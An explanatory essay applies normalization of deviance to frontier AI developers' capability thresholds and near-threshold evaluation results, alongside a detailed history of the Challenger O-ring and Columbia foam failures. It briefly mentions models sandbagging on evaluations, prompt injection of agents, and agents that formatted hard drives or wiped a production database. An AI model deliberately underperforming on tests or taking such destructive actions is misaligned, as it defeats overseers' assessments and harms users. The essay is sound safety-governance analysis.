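# Normalization of deviance and AI models that repeatedly score just under dangerous-capability thresholds

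## Capability thresholds and results that fall just short of them

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which a group comes to accept as normal a condition it once considered a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea to explain why NASA kept launching the Space Shuttle despite recurring damage to its booster seals, until Challenger broke apart in 1986. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used the idea too.

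Normalization of deviance might apply to the testing of new AI models for dangerous abilities. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have each named levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Each has also released models that came close to such a level but, in the company's own judgment, did not reach it. An outsider can learn little from a single close result, but when close results recur from one release to the next, it is fair to ask whether the company still treats them as warnings.

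### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. These tests usually cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which could speed up that research and bring the other dangers sooner. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes a single test from the wider assessment, in which experts work out what a set of results means for risk.

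Developers can often begin by comparing a new model with one they already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, they may not need to test further. If it does not, experts can identify a bottleneck for attackers, such as a lack of practical laboratory skill, and test whether the model removes it. Where no such bottleneck remains, developers can run a mock attack in which novices attempt the core steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed. The Forum adds that real assessments often mix these methods or run them side by side.

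Test scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model that saw the test questions during training will look more able than it is. A model will look less able than it is if it refuses to answer, deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging), or has testers who don't try hard enough. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and developers have fallen short at it. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 acknowledgment that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

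Tests also become saturated, which means that models score near the top and the results no longer distinguish safe from dangerous levels of ability. The developer then has to build a harder test or rely on judgment.

### From a score to a safeguard

A safety framework is a document in which a company states which dangerous abilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. The research organisation METR introduced the concept in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025 and that nine of them used capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in the framework, at which the company must adopt stronger safeguards.

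Governments have begun to ask for such thresholds too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess these thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a company that follows the code always has a threshold that its model could still approach.

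OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to two capability thresholds. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have robust safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, the duty begins during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. These rules may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way.

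These thresholds are described in words, and no test directly measures whether help was "meaningful". The company therefore chooses tests to stand in for the threshold, and someone has to judge whether a given score amounts to the ability described. The margin is the distance between a measured result and the level at which harm, or a required response, begins. It is hard to state because the result is a score while the level is a verbal description. Anthropic ran into this difficulty early. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of models, but in October 2024 the company reported that its techniques could not give confident predictions of such a buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions and observation instead. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, still complains in its scorecard, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), that company frameworks sometimes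 lack quantitative thresholds.

Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, sets an alert threshold slightly below each of its capability thresholds, which its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls "critical capability levels". An alert threshold is a test result meant to flag a model family that could reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which will usually involve safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold itself. Google may also adjust alert thresholds when progress is so fast that the gap below the critical level no longer seems adequate. Resetting a badly placed threshold is good practice, but a company that was getting used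 to the alerts might also do it, so the reasons Google gives for a change matter a great deal.

Anthropic's current policy fits the usual definition of a capability threshold only loosely. Until February 2026, the company committed to safeguards that would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists two sets of measures for each threshold. The first is the company's own plans, and the second is a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic hopes to meet but does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development.

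People inside the company make the capability determination, the formal judgment of whether a model has reached a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises top leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. After approving a risk report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead rests largely on risks that other developers impose anyway. At Google, "the appropriate governance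 function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information a reader would need, or if the trust requests a review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. The Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks across the industry lacked genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

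### Three kinds of close result

A near-threshold result may be a score just under the threshold. For example, a company might treat its biological threshold as reached if novices working with the model complete 60 percent of a mock laboratory protocol. If they complete 56 percent, the company records the model as below the threshold and releases it with its ordinary safeguards. But if only thirty novices took part, chance could easily account for the four-point shortfall.

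A test cutoff may instead be an alert that prompts closer review. Suppose the capability threshold is the ability to break into well-defended corporate networks without human help, and the developer has set its alert at six out of ten practice networks. A new model breaks into seven. Experts study the attempts, find that the practice networks had no active defenders, and conclude that the model has not reached the threshold. The alert worked as intended because it prompted that review.

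The company may also be unable to rule the capability out. A rule-out is a determination, based on evidence thought sufficient, that a model lacks the capability. Suppose the threshold is the ability to replace a junior AI researcher, and a model gets near-perfect marks on every research test the company has. Because the tests have saturated, the company asks twenty of its researchers whether the model could do a junior colleague's job, and seventeen say no. The company must then decide what to conclude from the other three.

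For a score, an outsider would want an error range and some account of how hard the testers tried. An alert comes with a record of what the company had said it would do, so an outsider can compare its conduct with its plan. When the company cannot rule the capability out, the decision depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. Saturated tests cannot settle whether the model has the capability, so the people who want to release it have no case if they must show that it lacks the capability, but the release goes ahead if objectors must show that it has it.

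In February 2026, Anthropic judged a model to be below its threshold for automated AI research but conceded that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult". That August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in an unreleased model. By the time it published *Path to Astra* (2026), less than four weeks later, it had decided that the model met the threshold.

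A framework's wording can settle in advance how to treat some near-threshold results. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Read literally, this wording requires more than a score below the threshold. The model in the first invented example above, which scored 56 percent against a threshold of 60, would have a hard time qualifying.

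### Why a run of close results causes concern

The worry is that results close to a threshold will gradually come to seem normal. A company releases a model that came close, and nothing visibly bad happens. When the next model comes as close or a little closer, the earlier release serves as a precedent for going ahead. After several rounds, people expect results that would once have alarmed them, even though nobody decided to lower the standard or produced new evidence that the margin was safe.

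The common practice of comparing a new model with an earlier one could contribute to normalization of deviance. The Frontier Model Forum accepts, as one argument for safety, that a new model performs similarly to an earlier one that safeguards have made safe, provided the developer applies similar safeguards again. This is reasonable for a single comparison, but small increases can add up over several. If a company examines one model carefully and each of the next five scores three points higher than the one before, each will be similar to its predecessor, but the fifth will score fifteen points above the model the company originally examined. A stricter comparison, which requires the new model to score lower than the approved one, avoids this problem.

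Developers can also explicitly count a lack of past incidents as evidence of safety. Google lists the historical incidence and severity of related events among the considerations that can support a finding of acceptable risk. OpenAI is more guarded, and says in a footnote to its framework that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

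There is a good innocent explanation for a run of close results. If ability rises in small steps from model to model, several models will probably score just below any given threshold before one crosses it. Alerts are also supposed to go off before a model becomes dangerous. A company that classified every model correctly would therefore have the same run of close results as one that was slowly becoming less careful. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what each company did with the results and whether its standard of evidence changed.

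### How the idea reached writing about AI

The phrase became common in AI through computer security, where it had little to do with test scores. Johann Rehberger's 2025 essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on his security blog Embrace The Red, used it to describe a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents that act on a user's behalf. Such models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text, for instance in a web page, that the model then follows as an instruction. Rehberger criticized vendors for knowing this and still letting unchecked output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so people stop checking.

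Willison (2025) discussed the essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a blog post of 10 December, because he too wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused headline-grabbing economic damage. Pike (2025) had compared AI to the shuttle accident before either man, in *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster*, published three weeks before Willison's post.

Normalization of deviance is in some ways easier to recognize in insecure deployments than in releases just below a capability threshold. Security engineers have a settled rule that a system should not act on untrusted output without a check, and anyone who inspects the product can see whether its makers broke that rule. Small failures are also common; Rehberger mentions agents that formatted hard drives and wiped a production database. A company that releases a model just below a capability threshold may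 have broken no rule. It ran its tests, made its determination and followed its framework, and the harm the threshold represents may never have happened anywhere.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, September 2026) argues that each uneventful release raises the baseline for the next. To its authors' knowledge, it is the first sustained application of the concept to the frontier developers themselves. It does not specifically discuss near-threshold scores.

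## O-ring erosion before Challenger

NASA flew 24 shuttle missions before it lost Challenger on the 25th. On at least 14 of those 24, hot gas reached the booster seals whose history Vaughan studied. Engineers recorded what they had expected, what they found after each flight and why they thought it was safe to fly again, so we can see when their standard changed and what evidence they had for changing it.

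### The joint and its two seals

The shuttle launched with two solid rocket boosters, which Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel segments full of solid fuel. At each "field joint" between segments, the rim of one fitted into a slot in the other, and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. Engineers expected ignition pressure to push the putty toward the rings and compress the air in between, forcing the primary ring tightly into the gap. The secondary ring was a backup. Another pair of rings sealed the joint between the case and the nozzle.

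In *An Accident Rooted in History*, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, let alone burn them. By that standard, even shallow erosion was an anomaly.

The joint had shown a fault before the shuttle first flew. In a 1977 test, Thiokol used water to pressurize a motor case to one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The joint opened, though the company's analysis had predicted it would close. This "joint rotation" reduced the compression on the O-rings, especially the secondary one. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". A January 1979 memo, which Ray wrote and his branch chief signed, also called Thiokol's defense of the joint "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the rotation would cause significant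 problems. The program tightened the fit with larger O-rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design.

In November 1980, NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. After more tests, Marshall's managers concluded that they could not count on it, and on 17 December 1982 they changed the rating to Criticality 1, meaning the joint had no backup. NASA required a backup, so headquarters approved a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases, and they kept citing it as a reason to accept damage to the primary ring.

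### The damage, flight by flight

Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that began with the contractors and ended at headquarters. The Commission's appendix *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* traces how participants in these meetings assessed the O-rings. The table combines the appendix's erosion depths with the joint temperatures in the main report. Nine other flights had no damage to these rings, and NASA lost the boosters from the fourth flight at sea.

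| Flight | Joint temperature (°F) | Deepest field-joint erosion (inches) | Deepest nozzle-joint erosion (inches) | Treatment in later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, Nov 1981 | 70 | 0.053 | none | No mention before the next flight |
| STS-6, Apr 1983 | 67 | none | heat only | No mention before the next flight |
| 41-B, Feb 1984 | 57 | 0.040 | 0.039 | "Acceptable" |
| 41-C, Apr 1984 | 63 | heat only | 0.034 | No mention at the top-level review |
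| 41-D, Aug 1984 | 70 | 0.028 | 0.046 | "Allowable" |
| 51-C, Jan 1985 | 53 | 0.038 | soot only | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-D, Apr 1985 | 67 | none | 0.068 | No mention in any review |
| 51-B, Apr 1985 | 75 | none | 0.171 | "Closed" |
| 51-G, Jun 1985 | 70 | none | 0.023 | No mention in any review |
| 51-F, Jul 1985 | 81 | none | heat only | Reviewers noted the lack of damage |
| 51-I, Aug 1985 | 76 | none | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
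| 61-A, Oct 1985 | 75 | soot only | 0.075 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, Nov 1985 | 76 | none | 0.039 | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 61-C, Jan 1986 | 58 | 0.004 | 0.011 | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

The worst erosion in a field joint, the kind of joint that failed on Challenger, came on the second mission, and no later flight before Challenger matched it. But damage became much more common, and new kinds appeared. On 41-D, a little gas slipped past a primary ring before it had sealed, which engineers called blow-by. Blow-by is more dangerous than a jet of gas striking a ring already in place, because the gas eats away the rubber while the ring is still moving into position. On 51-C, the coldest launch up to then, blow-by left black soot around almost a third of one joint, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time.

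A safety check contributed to the erosion. Technicians tested the seals by pumping air between the two rings, but at low pressure the putty could hide a faulty ring. NASA raised the pressure in steps to 200 pounds per square inch, and the air blew holes in the putty that later let hot gas through. In the first nine flights, only one field joint had shown damage. Of the next 15 flights, all checked at the higher pressure, six had field-joint damage. For nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. Thiokol and Marshall knew about this side effect and accepted it to make sure the check worked.

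The damage to 51-B's nozzle joint alarmed both organizations. When Thiokol took the joint apart in June 1985, it found that the primary ring had never sealed and that gas had also eroded the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by placing a launch constraint on the nozzle joint, but he placed none on the field joints. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint stood until engineers had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. A transcript from the Presidential Commission's hearings lists six missions under the constraint before Challenger, from 51-F to 61-C, and Mulloy waived it for all of them. He told the Commission that a constraint required reviewers to check whether the latest damage was within their experience and whether the earlier analysis still held.

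In December 1985, Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in Marshall's tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, testified that he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal, but staff mistakenly marked the problem closed five days before Challenger flew.

### Vaughan's five-step cycle

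In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls finding a five-step sequence that repeated launch after launch. An inspection turns up a signal of potential danger, officials formally acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. When the shuttle returns safely, the acceptance becomes a precedent.

The first full round of damage, analysis and acceptance began with O-ring erosion on mission 41-B in February 1984. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall gave the problem a tracking number. Thiokol then calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and it cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. In late March, the top-level review accepted the possibility of some erosion on the next mission, 41-C, which flew on 6 April.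 The standard, which had originally allowed no hot gas on the rings, now allowed almost a tenth of an inch of erosion. NASA's deputy administrator also ordered a formal review of the seals, but 41-C did not have to wait for it, and Thiokol did not deliver its final answer until August 1985.

Flight 51-C prompted another review of the O-rings in January 1985. Mulloy sent an urgent message asking for a history of all O-ring damage. Thiokol acknowledged that cold had made blow-by more likely and that the same could happen on the next flight, but called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". By the time the matter reached headquarters on 21 February, an 18-page briefing had shrunk to a short entry that did not mention temperature. The entry justified the risk by the brief exposure to gas and the presence of a backup seal, and it cited the 41-C review.

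That review had accepted erosion of a ring that still held back the gas, but headquarters was now using the review to accept gas getting past the ring. Headquarters was also relying on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier. A payload problem kept the mission under review from flying, but NASA used its boosters on 51-B, which had the worst erosion of any flight.

By November 1985, Mulloy could describe the damage to 61-A as "within previously accepted experience". He was now judging the damage by what earlier reviews had accepted rather than by what the designers had intended.

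### Why nobody stopped it

Vaughan gives three causes, which she thinks produced the pattern only in combination. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, she found the same three causes behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

She calls the first "the production of culture": the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters built up a shared belief that the joint was safe. They expected a new, reusable vehicle to come back with some damage, and the damage they saw rarely looked like a clear warning. Sometimes the signals were mixed, as when two undamaged flights followed 41-D. The damage to 51-C seemed a weak signal because it followed record cold in Florida, which was unlikely to recur. Later in 1985, damage was so common that it seemed routine. The engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had helped to write the earlier assessments. NASA also required a finding of "acceptable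 risk" for parts throughout the shuttle, so the phrase alarmed nobody.

Her second cause, "the culture of production", is the pressure to keep flying. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budgets and made efficiency the measure of success, and the shuttle depended on income from commercial satellite launches. Engineers and managers came to see compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job. A booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachute problems than on the joints, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster, while eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences. NASA stopped flights for faults it considered a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

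Vaughan's third cause is "structural secrecy": NASA's organization hid how serious the problem was, without anyone intending to. Thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run their own tests. The shrinking briefing on 51-C fits this account well. But in August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged that history detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, so structural secrecy cannot explain why headquarters did not insist on one.

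### Feynman and the "safety factor"

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, criticized the reasoning behind these acceptances in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Officials had noted that the erosion on 51-C went only a third of the way to the center of the ring, whereas in a cutting experiment the ring had failed only when the cut reached the center. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load, in case the load is heavier or the steel weaker than the engineers think. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not designed to erode either, so erosion showed that something was wrong and could not be evidence of safety.

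Feynman also distrusted the model that predicted how deep erosion could go. Its makers had fitted a curve to data on a similar material, and some points lay at twice the curve's value and others at half. Erosion twice as deep as predicted would therefore have been unsurprising, even without accounting for the unpredictable holes in the putty.

The margin was also smaller than Mulloy suggested to the Commission. He compared the deepest field-joint erosion so far, 0.053 inches, with tests in which a ring still sealed after losing 0.125 inches, a factor of about two and a half. But for some time the readiness reviews had compared a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches with a test at 0.095, a margin of about 5 percent.

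Vaughan rejects Feynman's comparison of NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, because engineering analysis as well as past success had convinced people that they could fly safely. She is right that they had more than luck to go on, and revising a standard is reasonable when tests show that it was too strict. But the predicted maximum erosion held only if the primary ring sealed, and on 51-B the primary ring in a nozzle joint did not. The erosion was almost twice the original prediction and well over twice a more recent one of 0.070 inches. NASA blamed a leak check at too low a pressure and raised the pressure for later nozzles. The astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the Commission, asked Mulloy why the failure of the nozzle analysis had not cast doubt on the similar analysis for the field joints. He replied that the field joints already had the higher-pressure check. His answer addressed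 the risk that the check would miss a faulty ring, but it did not show that engineers understood how hot gas would behave in the joint.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F for Challenger's launch the next morning. Cold stiffens rubber, so a cold O-ring is slower to follow the metal as the joint opens. In a Thiokol bench test the year before, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped.

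The Presidential Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs that evening's conference call between Thiokol in Utah and NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly explained the danger. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their temperature when 51-C launched.

NASA's managers challenged the recommendation. One participant pointed out that soot had also got past the rings on 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that 51-C had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when they asked him to. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful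 flights without it, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then rejoined the call and recommended launching.

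The burden of proof had been reversed. Boisjoly testified that the contractor normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. Lund also said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could prove that the seals would fail, since some O-rings had held on earlier cold flights, but under the usual rule that uncertainty would have kept Challenger on the ground.

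Other participants remembered the call differently. Hardy thought it was much like earlier discussions of flight readiness, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. But Boisjoly and Lund gave similar accounts even though they ended the night on opposite sides, and neither had an obvious reason to invent what he described.

The engineers had stronger evidence than they realized. The managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damage and found no pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. (The count must refer to field joints, since nozzle joints had damage on many warm flights.) The higher leak-check pressure does not explain the difference. Of the 15 flights whose field joints were tested at that pressure, all four cold ones had damage,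 compared with two of the eleven warmer ones.

Mulloy and his superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, treated the dispute as settled and did not tell the officials in charge of the launch about it. Challenger took off with its joints at an estimated 31°F.

### Wrongdoing, mistake or power

After the accident, most people concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to stay on schedule. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarizes the Commission's view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Managers who knew were guilty of misconduct, but those who only should have known may have made the kind of mistake that Vaughan describes.

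Vaughan began by looking for misconduct, but gave up that explanation after she examined three of the most controversial supposed rule violations and found that all of them followed NASA's rules. She writes that a waiver at NASA was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review, but members of the Commission had taken Mulloy's waivers to mean that he was ignoring the launch constraint. She also argues that the Commission's choice of witnesses made its account misleading, because fifteen working engineers took part in the call and the Commission heard only from the seven who had opposed the launch. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan concludes that the launch was a mistake and that "no rules were violated".

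That last claim is too strong. The Commission found that NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management and that Marshall had not done so. The waivers also fit poorly with Marshall's own definition of a constraint, because Mulloy had reason to expect more erosion and argued only that the shuttle could survive it. None of this shows that he thought the launch would kill anyone. Normalization and misconduct can occur together, since people who no longer see a hazard as serious may be more willing to bend the rules about it.

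The engineers' accounts partly support Vaughan. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions, because tests suggested that the secondary ring would seal in the first moments after ignition. But in July 1985, he had warned Thiokol's management of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight unless the company set up a team to fix the joint. Vaughan plays down this memo because it used the word "catastrophe", a standard NASA category for the effects of a failure. Managers may have read the memo that way, but the category does not explain the fear Boisjoly described. When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

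Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, did not regard the launch as normal. He testified that he kept arguing with Mulloy during the company's private discussion. He did not believe every part of the booster was qualified to fly even at 40°F, and he could not understand how NASA could accept a recommendation to launch below that. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved the flight if something went wrong.

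The sociologist Charles Perrow complained that Vaughan attributes to culture what she should attribute to power. The final teleconference before the launch gives his objection some support. NASA was Thiokol's customer, and Boisjoly had warned months earlier that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor. The engineers did not change their minds during Thiokol's private discussion, but four managers made the decision without them.

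Vaughan can reply that power is already part of her theory. Her culture of production includes the budget decisions of the White House and Congress and engineers' habit of deferring to rank. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but that he was not "of that grade structure". In *System Effects*, Vaughan criticizes the Commission for overlooking managers' power over engineers.

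Diane Vaughan's account is most convincing for the years before 1985, when engineers and managers largely agreed that the O-ring erosion was acceptable. By the summer of 1985, some engineers no longer thought so. The night before the launch, the engineers who spoke up opposed it, but it went ahead because their managers had the authority to overrule them.

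## Foam strikes before Columbia

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle to a problem it had known about since the first shuttle flight. During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and breached the heat shield on the left wing. Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Managers discussed the strike during the flight and decided that any damage could be repaired after landing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how they had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance issue.

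### A rule that no flight met

The shuttle's External Tank held liquid oxygen and hydrogen so cold that thick ice would have formed on the outside without insulation. Ice breaking off at launch could damage the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, so workers covered the tank in foam. They shaped some of the thickest pieces by hand, including two "bipod ramps" over the fittings that joined the tank to the front of the orbiter.

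NASA's specification allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, except insulation that wore away normally in the heat of the climb. Designers assumed that only tiny pieces would strike the orbiter, and they required its heat shield to withstand impacts of 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-ounce weight dropped from an inch.

On the shuttle's first flight, in 1981, debris damage forced NASA to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterward that they would have had trouble clearing Columbia to fly if they had known there would be so much debris. Debris hit the shuttle on every later mission. Foam came off on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures.

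Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp. The Board confirmed that the ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one in ten.

| Mission | Foam missing (inches) | How NASA treated the loss |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, Jun 1983 | 19 × 12 | Anomaly; closed after tile repairs |
| STS-32R, Jan 1990 | Part of a hole up to 28 across | Anomaly; closed on the theory that there were gaps under the foam |
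| STS-50, Jun 1992 | 26 × 10 | Two anomalies; closed under two different labels |
| STS-52, Oct 1992 | 8 × 4 | Nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-62, Mar 1994 | 1 × 3 | Nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-112, Oct 2002 | 4 × 5 × 12 | "Action", not an anomaly |
| STS-107, Jan 2003 | About 20 × 10 × 6 | Anomaly, declared afterward |

### From hazard to maintenance job

After the 1983 foam loss, NASA declared an "In-Flight Anomaly", which meant that before the next launch someone had to resolve the problem or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle or its crew. Managers closed the anomaly once technicians had repaired the tiles, with no mention in the paperwork of stopping the foam from coming off again.

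In December 1988, debris from a booster's nose cap knocked a tile off Atlantis and exposed the skin. NASA told the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm, and it switched to a better nose-cap material afterward. The missing tile happened to lie over a thick aluminum plate. The commander, Robert Gibson, later told the Board that without the plate, hot gas might have burned through.

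Foam got less attention. In 1990, NASA began to call it a "turnaround" issue, a matter of how long repairs took between flights. In March 1992, for the first time, it launched a mission before closing the foam anomaly from the previous one. That June, ramp foam caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. The office that oversaw how the shuttle's parts worked together closed the case by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the tank office closed it by saying that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue".

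These labels contradicted each other under NASA's own definitions. An accepted risk was a real threat that NASA understood, could not completely eliminate and thought unlikely to recur. A problem that was "no safety-of-flight issue" posed no threat. Foam loss met neither definition, because it recurred constantly and NASA did not understand it. Tests after the accident indicated that two mechanisms that engineers had blamed for much of the shedding could not operate under launch conditions.

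In 1993, managers closed two more foam anomalies by calling the debris "in-family", meaning that NASA had previously seen, analyzed and understood such a problem. Even performance outside design limits could count as in-family if the program approved it. The Board called the label "a strange term indeed for a violation of system requirements".

When a 1997 flight came back with 109 marks more than an inch across, NASA engineers judged the damage "out-of-family", meaning outside the expected range. Over the next nine missions, they thinned the foam on the affected panels and added vent holes. They closed the anomaly when shedding fell to an "acceptable level", which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted was only the level of earlier flights.

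Managers also had some reason to think the danger was small. In a 1990 study, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck put the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per mission, and attributed about 40 percent of that risk to debris. But their estimate covered only the tiles, and the foam hit Columbia on the front edge of the wing, which had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon instead.

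### The strike of October 2002

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds into mission STS-112, a chunk of the left bipod ramp hit the ring that joined a booster to the tank. It left a gouge about four inches wide and three inches deep in the ring's insulation.

NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as the agency had done for every earlier ramp loss it knew about. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, chaired the meeting that decided against it. Managers instead assigned the tank office an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December, although the next shuttle, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. Declaring an anomaly would have required an answer before STS-113 could fly. Managers later moved the deadline until after Columbia's flight. Because they had assigned only an action, the rules did not require Columbia's own readiness review to discuss the foam, and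 its documents do not mention the October strike.

The Board thought the schedule had influenced this choice. NASA had committed to launching a key section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and headquarters distributed a screen saver that counted down to the date. STS-113 also had to bring home a station crew before the crew's stay exceeded 180 days. Some senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but the Board was more convinced by the workers who felt it.

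Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, told the STS-113 readiness review on 31 October that the tank was safe to fly with no added risk. He argued that foam had never caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights and that neither the ramp's design nor the way workers made it had changed. He also said that highly experienced people had done the work and that the probability of losing ramp foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights".

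The ramp's design had in fact changed. The workers' experience offered little reassurance, since equally experienced workers had finished the ramp that had just come apart. An unchanged probability meant only that NASA had not fixed the problem. As with the O-rings, the strongest argument was that every shuttle had survived the damage so far.

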